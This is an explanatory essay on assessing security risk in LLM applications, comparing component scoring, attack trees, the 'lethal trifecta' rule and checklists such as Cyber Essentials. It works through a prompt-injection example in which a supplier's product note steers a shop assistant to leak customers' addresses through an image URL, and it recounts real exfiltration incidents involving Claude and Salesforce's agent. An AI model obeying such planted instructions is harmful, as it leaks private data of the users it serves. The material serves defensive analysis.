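Suppose the shop has fixed two of its worst faults. The lookup tool now returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and the web page no longer runs code from answers. Three smaller weaknesses remain, with these illustrative scores:

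| Weakness | What an attacker gains from it alone | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews suppliers' notes | A supplier can make the assistant give wrong answers about products | 4.3 |
| The lookup tool gives the model a customer's full details, even for a question about a delivery date | Someone who has taken over one customer's account sees that customer's address | 4.3 |
| The web page loads images from any website | An outsider can learn that someone viewed an answer | 4.3 |

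Each score is near the bottom of the Medium band, so the developer would probably postpone fixing all three. But a dishonest supplier can combine them. The supplier adds a line to the kettle's product notes instructing the assistant to look up the customer's details and put them in the web address of an image. When a logged-in customer asks how to descale the kettle, the page requests that image from the supplier's server, which records the customer's name and home address. The same note works on every logged-in customer who asks about the kettle.

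Fixing any one of the three weaknesses would stop this attack. The quickest fix is probably to let the page load images only from the shop's own website, which might take a developer an hour. A ranking of single components gives the developer no reason to do that first. The shop's team drew a diagram of how data moves between components, which might help someone notice the attack, but then scored the threats one component at a time.

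### What 295 security advisories show about combinations

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 advisories (public notices of flaws in software packages) that the code-hosting site GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. The researchers searched for terms such as "llm" and the names of models and agent frameworks, then checked by hand what each of the 133 affected packages does. They judged that 84 packages were built around language models and that another 16 often support them. These 100 packages accounted for 260 of the advisories.

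The researchers randomly selected 100 of the 260 advisories. Two of the researchers independently labeled each advisory with one or more categories from the 2025 LLM Top 10. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.76. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that depends less on how rare a label is, was 0.95.

Supply chain was the most common label, on 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency on 20 and prompt injection on 18. Sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption were on 17 each. More than one label applied to 37 advisories, but that number could easily have been anywhere from 30 to 44 in another random sample of 100 advisories from the same 260.

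The researchers also counted how often each pair of labels appeared together. The last column below shows how many advisories would have both labels if the two were unrelated. For prompt injection and excessive agency, for example, the expected number is 18% × 20% of 100 advisories, or 3.6.

| Pair of labels | Advisories with both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain and excessive agency | 12 | 8.8 |
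| Prompt injection and excessive agency | 10 | 3.6 |
| Prompt injection and improper output handling | 10 | 2.2 |
| Excessive agency and improper output handling | 8 | 2.4 |
| Supply chain and information disclosure | 8 | 7.5 |
| Supply chain and prompt injection | 6 | 7.9 |

The first pair, which Shifat and colleagues highlight because it is the most common, occurs only slightly more often than it would by chance, since nearly half the advisories have the supply chain label. The pairs among prompt injection, excessive agency and output handling are better evidence of a pattern. Seven advisories had all three labels, and 13 of the 18 prompt injection advisories had at least one of the other two. In one of the seven, an attacker's prompt influences what the model sends to a tool, and the system passes that output unchecked to a component that runs commands.

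By contrast, at least 13 of the 17 advisories on unbounded consumption had no other label, so a team can probably assess a flood of messages separately from other risks without missing much.

The underlying coding errors were familiar, such as running an attacker's text as a command or as code. Of the 20 excessive agency advisories, eight involved command injection. A rater might rate such a flaw as unlikely to be exploited if only the model can call the faulty tool, but an attacker who can control what the model writes can exploit it through the model.

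### What the advisories can't show

An advisory usually describes one flaw in one package, but it can carry several labels because one flaw can fit several categories, as the kettle refund does. The study is therefore good evidence that attacks on these packages often pass through the prompt, the output and a tool, but weaker evidence that separate, moderately rated flaws often combine.

Such a database would never list the shop's address leak, because the leak results from how the shop connected its components rather than from a flaw in any single package. A count of package flaws can't show how common combinations of this kind are.

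The choice of database also affects the shares. It covers only packages that other developers can install, which probably explains much of the 44% for supply chain. No advisory in the sample had the labels for misinformation or leaked hidden instructions, perhaps because people rarely report those problems as package flaws. The keyword search will have missed advisories that don't mention language models. The advisories record only disclosed flaws, so they don't show how often attackers exploited those flaws or how much damage the attacks did.

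### Component-driven and system-driven analysis

*Risk Management & Governance* (Burnap, 2021), a chapter of a reference work on cyber security, explains the UK National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) distinction between component-driven and system-driven analysis. Component-driven analysis examines what could go wrong with each part of a system. System-driven analysis starts with the purpose of the whole system and the outcomes it must never produce, then works down to how the parts could interact to produce them.

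For the shop, a component-driven question is "How could someone misuse the lookup tool?" A system-driven question is "How could a customer's address reach someone outside the shop?" Answering the second question leads to the supplier's note and the image, even if nobody had thought either was serious.

The NCSC recommends component-driven methods for individual technical parts and for simpler systems whose connections are well understood. It recommends system-driven methods for breaches that come from complex interactions or have no single point of failure. System-driven methods are also useful before the design is final, when a shop, for example, could still decide that its model should never receive home addresses.

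Burnap notes that system-driven analysis may take more resources and is necessary only when a system is complex. The staff version of the assistant has no tools, so a review of its parts would probably find most of its problems. The refund version has two tools, relies on outside suppliers and serves the public, which makes the extra work easier to justify.

When the NCSC revised its guidance, it said that using both perspectives remained important. According to JD Supra's *UK NCSC Revises Risk Management Guidance*, the revision of 26 June 2023 presents both as tools to choose from depending on the problem. Attack trees are another of these tools.

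### Scoring a whole attack path

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, published a method in March 2026 for scoring such trees and comparing defences. They call the diagrams attack-defence trees because each defence is attached to the step it makes harder. The method has five steps:

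1. Draw a separate tree for each goal, such as leaking patient records.
2. Divide each attack into preconditions, which put the attacker in position, and execution, which is the attack itself. Someone might steal a doctor's password and then inject a prompt.
3. Score how easy each step is, using the exploitability part of CVSS 3.1.
4. If the attacker can choose between steps, take the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest. If every step is necessary, take the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker.
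5. Add the impact once, at the goal.

The exploitability formula is:

**E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI**

The four factors are numbers for the attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. E can't exceed 3.89, the value for an easy network attack that needs no account and no help from a victim. A design on paper has no known flaws to score, so Nagaraja and Bahsi used published ratings of similar flaws in other products.

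Raters add impact only at the attack's final goal because one step can serve several attacks. Stealing a session, for example, could lead to a harmful treatment or a leaked record, and it is equally difficult in both cases. If raters also gave the stolen session its own impact score, they would count the same harm twice.

In their example, the attacker has two possible preconditions, with scores of 2.8 and 1.6, and must then carry out an execution step with a score of 2.1:

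- The attacker chooses the easier precondition, so the score for that stage is 2.8.
- The attacker needs both stages, so the path scores the lower of 2.8 and 2.1, which is 2.1.
- The goal has a high impact on confidentiality and none on anything else. CVSS gives that a value of 0.56, and 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60.
- The total is 2.1 + 3.60 = 5.7, which is Medium.

The shop can score its address leak in the same way. Each of the three weaknesses has an exploitability of 2.84, and the attack needs all of them, so the path's exploitability is also 2.84. The impact is 3.60 because many customers' addresses would leak. The sum is 6.44, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5.

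The path therefore scores 6.5, although each part scored 4.3. The whole increase comes from impact, because the path takes the lowest exploitability score among its parts and so can't be rated easier to exploit than any of them. The path is still rated Medium, so a team that looked only at the label might postpone it.

### The healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi applied the method to a representative design for a healthcare assistant and did not test a working hospital system. The assistant answers patients and clinicians, reads medical records and calls outside services such as translators. The attacker's three goals were to interfere with medical procedures, leak patient records and block access to them.

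Of the 15 main branches in the three trees, 13 scored 7.5. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had found that CVSS inputs vary little between attacks on language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi expected scores for whole paths to differ more, but on this evidence they don't, at least before anyone adds defences. Nagaraja and Bahsi say the scores are similar because most of the attacks are easy, work over a network and have one high impact. They recommend using the scores to compare defences, and looking at the trees to see how two attacks with the same score differ.

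The trees do show that prompt injection and weak authentication, which lets people in without properly checking who they are, recur under all three goals. Nagaraja and Bahsi call such shared weaknesses choke points, where one defence can weaken several attacks.

A shared weakness is a choke point only if attackers can't go around it. For any of the seven attacks on access to the records, an attacker needs either weak authentication or an input channel with no traffic limit. Both weaknesses score 3.89, so fixing authentication alone would leave all seven attack scores unchanged.

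Nagaraja and Bahsi compared four sets of defences against prompt injection. They rated each control from 1 to 4 by how much engineering work, infrastructure and running effort it requires and how much it inconveniences users.

| Defences | Path exploitability | Total score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Make one precondition harder, by tying sessions to known devices | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
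| Make all preconditions harder, with measures such as stronger logins and narrower permissions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Make only the injection harder, by cleaning up the input and separating it from instructions | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Make all preconditions harder and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Making all preconditions harder lowers exploitability the most, and adding human approval doesn't lower it further. Making only the injection harder achieves about three-quarters of the maximum reduction with three controls instead of six, so it looks like the best value for a small team. The cost levels only show an order, so nobody can calculate an exact reduction per dollar, and six controls at levels 2 and 3 could cost far more than one at level 4.

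The best place to add controls differs between attacks. For tampering with the software that passes tasks between the model and its tools, controls on the attack itself lowered exploitability to 1.62, as low as any combination reached.

Nagaraja and Bahsi also assume that each of the cheap controls against injection is enough to raise the attack's complexity from low to high. The cheapest, a separate channel for untrusted input, would apparently give the full reduction to 2.22 by itself. This seems to overstate its effect, since no known way of separating text reliably stops prompt injection.

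### What the path score leaves out

CVSS exploitability scores are calculated from fixed weights that nobody derived from success rates in this kind of system. A score of 3.8 therefore doesn't mean a step is twice as likely to succeed as one with a score of 1.9. Because the scores aren't probabilities, a team can't turn a path score into an expected loss.

Taking the lowest score also ignores the length of a path. An attack with ten necessary steps that each score 2.8 gets the same score as an attack with one such step. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, the one-step attack would succeed half the time and the ten-step attack about once in 1,000 attempts.

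The steps of a real attack are often related, because someone skilled enough for the hardest one can usually manage the others. Suppose the scores were probabilities. If success at the hardest step guaranteed success at the rest, the probability of the whole path would equal the lowest probability among its steps. Without that guarantee it could be lower, so the minimum would be an upper limit. Similarly, the maximum over alternative ways in would be a lower limit on the chance that at least one works. Five independent ways in with a 20% chance each give an attacker a 67% chance of getting in, but the maximum is 20%.

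The shop's address leak shows the effect in CVSS scores. The attacker needs a supplier's account and a customer who asks about the kettle. Either requirement alone reduces exploitability to 2.84, and taking the minimum counts only one of them. A rater who scored the whole attack as a single flaw would count both, lowering exploitability to 2.07 and the total score from 6.5 to 5.7.

This is also why human approval added nothing in the healthcare case. Approval lowered the injection's score from 2.22 to 1.62, but the preconditions already limited the path's score to 1.62. In practice, a second barrier usually helps. If attackers got past each barrier 20% of the time, and the two were independent, they would get past both 4% of the time.

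The method handles ties incorrectly. Nagaraja and Bahsi let the preconditions affect the execution step's complexity. If most of the ways in have low complexity, the execution step does too, and otherwise it has high complexity. Suppose a system has one easy way in and an easy attack, so the path has an exploitability of 3.89 and a total of 7.5. Then someone adds a second way in that has high complexity. This creates a tie, so the rule changes the execution step to high complexity, which lowers the path's exploitability to 2.22 and the total to 5.9.

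The system's score has improved even though it has gained a weakness. Nagaraja and Bahsi call their rule of resolving ties as high complexity conservative, but high complexity lowers a score, so resolving ties as low would be more cautious. The rule affects their worked example, where one precondition has low complexity and the other high.

The trees are still just as useful for finding attacks. The shop could draw one for "a customer's address leaves the shop" in an afternoon, skip the scores, and look for the step that is easiest to block.

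### The lethal trifecta

A team without time to build attack trees can check directly for one dangerous combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent. A team can apply this rule without estimating likelihood. The shop's three moderate weaknesses together form this combination, since customers' details are private, suppliers' notes are untrusted, and the images send information out.

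Willison argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the full combination, and he distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. An attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version gets through. In a later post, Willison says that the outgoing channel is generally the easiest of the three to remove. An assistant is of little use if it can't read customers' orders or the shop's product notes, but it can usually work without loading images from other websites.

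OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. It limits outgoing network requests but does not try to keep injected instructions from reaching the model. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed it in June 2026 because it relies on fixed rules that an attacker's instructions can't override.

Fixed rules can still have gaps. The same collection describes a rule that limited Anthropic's Claude to opening web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but also let it follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher used a series of such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow those links.

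Meta's Rule of Two allows all three properties if a human approves the agent's actions, but approval may be weak protection when people have to give it constantly. Willison reports a study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission to act. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automated check would have blocked 89%. The shop's staff would probably do better than the testers because they would see far fewer requests, all about money. Still, the earlier assumption that approval prevents 90% of refund losses may be optimistic.

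Better models might eventually make the rule less important. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 attempted injections succeeded against its newest models running with the automated check. The result is strong, but if the true success rate were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in 20. The attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, and real attackers can look for others. Willison wants more independent confirmation and suggests that a malicious software package might still get through.

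The trifecta covers only data theft. Even if the shop blocked every outgoing request, a supplier's note could still trigger the kettle refund, which needs no private data and sends none out. The shop would need a second rule to prevent that, such as never letting text from suppliers trigger a payment.

### The same gap in a checklist

A checklist can miss the address leak just as a ranking can. Suppose an auditor checks the partly repaired assistant against these items:

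| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppliers must log in before they add notes | Pass |
| The lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's data | Pass |
| The web page removes code from answers | Pass |

All three results are correct, but the supplier can still collect customers' addresses. Burnap warns that treating risk assessment as a tick-box exercise can create a false sense of security, and three passing results could easily do that here.

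A checklist can include the few combinations that people already know are dangerous, such as the trifecta, which would fit on one line. Adding an item for every combination isn't practical, because the 57 items in Aona AI's template that apply to the shop would form 1,596 pairs and 29,260 groups of three.

A checklist item can also test for the harm directly. It might require a tester to plant an instruction in a supplier's note and confirm that no customer data leaves the site. The auditor wouldn't need to know in advance which weaknesses the attack would combine. AIUC-1's testers already work partly like this when they try to make an agent reach restricted data.

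Even a direct test can miss an unusual route for an attack. In September 2025, Willison described a leak that security researchers found in Salesforce's AI agent, which handles customer records. An outsider could submit instructions through a web form, and the agent would later follow them and send data out through an image, much as in the shop's case. Salesforce restricted images to approved websites, but one approved web address had expired, and the researchers registered it themselves.

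An auditor who asked whether Salesforce restricted images would have recorded a pass, and a tester who tried to send data to an ordinary outside server would have seen the restriction work. Someone had to check that every address on the approved list still belonged to a trusted owner to catch the fault.

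## Do fixed checklists reduce breaches?

A checklist can miss an attack like the Salesforce leak and still prevent most others. Showing that a checklist reduces breaches requires evidence that its controls would stop real attacks, that organisations which meet it suffer fewer breaches, and that meeting it caused the difference.

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme provides unusually good evidence on these points. The government launched it in 2014 for ordinary business IT, and it requires five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt software updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. According to NCSC, its predecessor chose the five controls after investigating attacks on several large organisations and concluding that one or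 more of the five would have stopped them.

### Would the five controls stop attacks?

Such, Vidler and colleagues at Lancaster University assessed the controls on paper in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015). They randomly selected 200 catalogued flaws from 2013 and 2014 that an attacker could exploit remotely with widely available tools. They then interviewed four small and medium-sized firms, in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality, to find out which flaws affected each firm's network. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would deal with each flaw. Such, Ciholas and colleagues later reported the results for the 137 flaws that affected at least one firm in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*.

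| Effect of the five controls | All 200 flaws | The 137 flaws that affected a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Full mitigation | 131 (65.5%) | 95 (69.3%) |
| Partial mitigation | 61 (30.5%) | 40 (29.2%) |
| No mitigation | 8 (4%) | 2 (1.5%) |

The UK government often cites a higher figure from this work. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (DSIT, 2024), a study for the UK's science and technology department, reports that the controls mitigated 99% of the flaws and that none were mitigated without them. The 99% includes 40 flaws that were only partly mitigated. For 38 of those, the controls would help only after the vendor released a patch, so an attacker could get in before then. About 70% is a fairer figure for full protection.

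The claim that no flaw was mitigated without the controls is based on a comparison with having no protection, but most uncertified firms have some. In a survey reported by Computer Weekly, only 3% of businesses and charities said they followed Cyber Essentials, but 22% of businesses had controls in all five of its areas.

The Lancaster researchers didn't carry out any attacks. They assumed that firms would apply the controls almost perfectly and left out insiders, targeted attacks and social engineering, such as phishing emails.

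In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues studied real breaches. A security company gave them 50 incident reports, 45 of which had enough detail to analyze. They drew each attack as a tree of events and marked the points where a control could have stopped it. The table shows how often the five Cyber Essentials controls alone would have been enough to stop the attack at the earliest step.

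| Type of incident | Breaches | Five controls alone would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 13 | 12 |
| Ransomware | 9 | 6 |
| Other malware | 8 | 5 |
| Phishing | 15 | 1 |
| **Total** | **45** | **24** |

Badva and colleagues give the total as 25, one more than their case-by-case results support. Over the whole first phase of an attack, the five controls alone would have been enough in only 17 cases. The other cases also needed measures such as staff education or monitoring.

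The two studies had different results for software updates. In the Lancaster study, updates helped mitigate more flaws than any other control. In the real breaches, they were relevant in 19 of 45 cases, the fewest of the five controls, while firewalls and secure configuration were each relevant in 39. The choice of sample probably explains much of the difference, because a catalogue of software flaws consists largely of problems that a patch can fix.

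The sample of 45 breaches may understate how well the controls work, because it excludes attacks that the controls stopped. But the researchers judged each case in hindsight, which makes it easier to see where a control would have helped.

The phishing result matters most for AI applications because prompt injection is more like phishing than like an unpatched flaw. The attacker uses misleading text, and no patch fully removes the weakness. The Lancaster study also excluded the additional weaknesses of systems a company builds for itself. A customer would therefore learn very little about the shop's refund tool from a Cyber Essentials certificate.

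### Do certified organisations make fewer insurance claims?

DSIT surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. The surveys mostly measured opinions. For example, 82% of the scheme's users were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations that had never been certified were about as confident as users in their own understanding of security. The evaluators thought this was probably overconfidence.

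The evaluation relies on insurance data for actual losses. It reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy, a figure from the NCSC's 2023 annual review based on 2022 claims.

A higher figure, 92%, has since become more prominent. It appears in *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, a review by IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim and that the government could "now prove" the scheme improves security. In early 2026, a UK government press release gave the same figure for "last year" and added "proving it works". Either the result was identical in a later year, or the government reused the old figure with a new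 date.

A percentage alone doesn't show how many claims it is based on. If 2 of 1,000 certified organisations made a claim and 25 of 1,000 uncertified ones did, the certified group would have made 92% fewer claims. Two more claims in that group would reduce the figure to 84%.

Some breaches may also never lead to a claim, because the organisation doesn't notice them or decides the loss is too small to claim for. Some organisations get cyber insurance through Cyber Essentials at no extra cost, and they may be less likely to remember they have it than firms that chose to buy a policy.

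### Selection effects

Even if the difference in claims is accurate, the certificate may not have caused it, because organisations choose whether to get certified and those that do may already be safer (a selection effect). The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, about 0.6%, held a certificate in February 2024, so certified organisations could easily be unrepresentative.

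DSIT found that users of the scheme rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. Users also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme, and 76% had taken further precautions. Those precautions, rather than the scheme's controls, may have prevented some of the claims.

In the following invented example, the certificate has no effect. Careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones have a 10% chance, whether or not they are certified.

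| | 2,000 certified organisations | 2,000 uncertified organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1,900, with 19 claims | 200, with 2 claims |
| Careless | 100, with 10 claims | 1,800, with 180 claims |
| Total claims | 29 | 182 |

The certified group makes 84% fewer claims, only because it contains more careful organisations.

In this example, selection could explain a difference of at most 90%, even if every certified organisation were careful and every uncertified one careless. For selection to explain the whole 92% difference, careless organisations would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones. Carefulness alone may not make that much difference, but it could combine with other traits. If careful firms were a quarter as likely to claim as careless ones, and firms with few computers a quarter as likely as firms with many, a careful firm with few computers could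 be one-sixteenth as likely to claim as a careless firm with many.

Selection can also hide a benefit. Government contract requirements were the most common main reason for getting certified, given by 35% of users. If government suppliers attract more attacks, certified organisations could have as many breaches as others even if the controls help. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, warns that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm can give spurious results.

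I can only speculate about these figures without the underlying claims, but they seem more likely to reflect both a real benefit and a selection effect than either alone.

### Evidence closer to cause and effect

Requiring certification reduces selection bias because careless organisations can't opt out. The wealth manager St James's Place required its partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus. NCSC says the network has more than 2,800 businesses and reports that security incidents fell by around 80%. This is in some ways better evidence than the insurance figures, but incidents may also have fallen because the company introduced other measures at the same time, or because it acted after an unusually bad year.

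Random selection would give a clearer answer. IASME reports that a funded programme helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations to get Cyber Essentials Plus for free. If twice as many had applied, the programme could have chosen 311 by lottery and compared them with the rest. Suppose 2% of uncertified organisations make a claim each year. After two years, the unsuccessful applicants would have made about 12 claims. If certification prevented 92% of claims, those chosen would have made about one, a convincing difference. If it prevented only a quarter, they would have made about nine, and the trial would be too small to distinguish the difference from chance.

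*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviews studies of how well individual security controls work. Attack surface management (limiting what outsiders can reach) consistently ranked first for effectiveness, and patch cadence (how promptly an organisation installs updates) ranked second. Woods and Seymour were both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer, which gives them relevant experience and a commercial interest in the subject.

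Woods and Seymour also point out that no authority collects such evidence and ranks controls by how well they work. Checklist writers could use such a ranking to decide which items to make mandatory. For the shop, the closest equivalent to reducing the attack surface would be limiting the assistant to logged-in customers or removing a tool it doesn't need. This extrapolates from ordinary IT, though, and the results may differ for AI applications.

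*Mind the security gap*, a 2023 dissertation, notes serious, high-profile breaches at UK organisations that held Cyber Essentials certification at the time. These cases show that certification doesn't prevent every breach, but not whether certified organisations have more or fewer breaches than others.

### What can go wrong with full compliance

An organisation can be breached because it ignored a checklist or because the checklist was inadequate. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for inadequacies in three US security standards, assuming that an organisation followed each standard exactly as written and did nothing more. This reading was stricter than the people who wrote the standards may have intended, but all four experts who later checked the findings had seen auditors use such documents as line-by-line checklists.

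At least three researchers examined each standard. They rated every problem by its probability, from unlikely to frequent, and its severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and used a matrix to combine the two into a risk level. They found 148 problems:

| Standard | Controls | Problems | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075, for tax data | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
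| PCI DSS, for card payments | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| NERC CIP 007-6, for the electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Some requirements could make security worse. The tax standard required organisations to change passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. Under two items in the card standard, auditors did extra checks only if a company had wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a company could avoid failing those checks by not having the controls. Other problems came from vague wording, such as "when feasible" in the grid standard.

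The experts reviewed 49 of the problems, giving priority to the most serious. They confirmed 36, meaning that they had seen the problem or its consequences themselves, called 10 plausible, and rejected three. The card expert confirmed 18 of 20 and the two tax experts confirmed 17 of 20, but the grid expert confirmed only one of nine. The grid expert, who had helped write the standards, called seven others plausible, partly because other grid standards cover some of the gaps.

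The tax and grid experts rated the problems as less likely than the researchers had, so the risk levels in the table depend on who did the rating. The study is good evidence that full compliance can leave serious weaknesses. But it didn't count breaches, so it doesn't show how often attackers exploit those weaknesses, or whether organisations would be safer without the standards.

Stevens and colleagues had mixed success reporting their findings. They contacted the IRS nine times over three months and received only automatic replies. The group revising the card standard had already made one change the researchers recommended, extending its rules from the part of the network that holds card data to the whole network, and was considering others. The findings were also raised in discussions about updating the grid standard.

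Many organisations go beyond the required controls. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes organisations that add their own measures to fill gaps in mandatory programmes. This is how a required minimum with local additions is supposed to work, but the additions make it harder to measure the effect of the minimum alone.

### Scoring AI guidance as if it were a checklist

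Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, adapted this kind of audit to three AI frameworks: NIST's AI risk framework, the EU's ALTAI (a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI), and a toolkit from the ICO (the UK's data protection regulator). Five researchers found 136 concerns, and four industry experts checked a subset.

Each concern gets a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives a risk score of up to 20. The researchers then calculated several measures for each framework, including a "compliance-security gap":

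**Gap = concerns rated high or extremely high / all concerns × 100**

NIST's gap is the share of listed concerns that were rated high. The researchers describe it as the share of identified risks that the framework fails to address, but the formula doesn't measure that, because the list includes only items they already considered inadequate. A framework with a single concern would have a gap of 100% if that concern were rated high.

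The published gaps also don't match the paper's own counts:

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Gap from these counts | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80% |

The corrected figures are almost the same for all three frameworks, so they give no reason to call the ICO toolkit the worst. Another passage in the paper gives NIST's gap as 56.41%. Madhavan and colleagues kept the original headline figures in the abstract of their July 2025 revision.

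The same formula would give misleading results for the three US standards. Stevens and colleagues judged the grid standard the strongest and the tax standard the weakest, but the formula would give the grid standard a larger gap (5 of 21, or 24%) than the tax standard (15 of 81, or 19%).

Two other measures have similar problems. One is the root cause score, which is the share of a framework's total risk that comes from one type of concern, such as vague wording. A framework's shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of types. ALTAI averages 0.33 only because its concerns fall into three types, and the other two frameworks average 0.25 because theirs fall into four.

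The "attack vector potential index" multiplies each type's share of the concerns by its share of the risk and adds up the results. It is highest when most concerns are of one type. ALTAI scores 0.51 because 19 of its 28 concerns are about poorly defined processes. If the researchers had found 19 concerns of each of the three types, all equally risky, its score would have been 0.33, despite having twice as many concerns.

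It also seems unfair to grade these documents as lists of controls. NIST says its framework isn't a checklist and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Madhavan and colleagues count undefined terms such as "acceptable limits" as security concerns, but a framework for many kinds of AI system can't set one limit for all of them. They acknowledge that the frameworks had other purposes, but say they tested them as security guides because organisations use them that way.

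If the shop followed only NIST's framework, it might write down who is responsible for the refund tool but never add an approval step. The audit's list of concerns could help the developer notice such omissions, though its percentages don't measure how secure the shop would be.

### Outcomes for AI standards and for risk ranking

The insurance figures come from ordinary IT and neither audit measured breaches, so this evidence can't show whether AI applications that meet AISVS, EN 304 223 or AIUC-1 have fewer breaches. These standards are also too new to have a long record. Insurers could eventually compare claims for certified and uncertified agents, but they would have to account for the same selection effects.

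Risk ranking should have to meet the same standard of evidence. The Cyber Essentials data compare organisations with and without a certificate, so they don't show whether ranking risks helps. The review by Woods and Seymour compares security measures, so it can help a team choose a control but doesn't show that teams choose better when they rank their risks first.

A simple comparison of companies would again mislead. Ranking takes expert time, so companies that do it well probably have larger security teams, which could reduce breaches with or without a ranking. Many companies also use both ranking and checklists. DSIT found that Cyber Essentials users reported carrying out additional risk assessments, so ranking may explain some of a certified company's results.

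Ranking is harder to test than a checklist because every team produces a different list, but a large company could still run a fair trial. It could take the teams behind 40 of its AI applications, randomly assign 20 to a checklist and 20 to risk ranking, and give every team the same budget. After three months, outside testers who didn't know which method each team had used would try to steal data and trigger payments. The company could then compare how much harm the testers caused under each method, without waiting years for enough real breaches.
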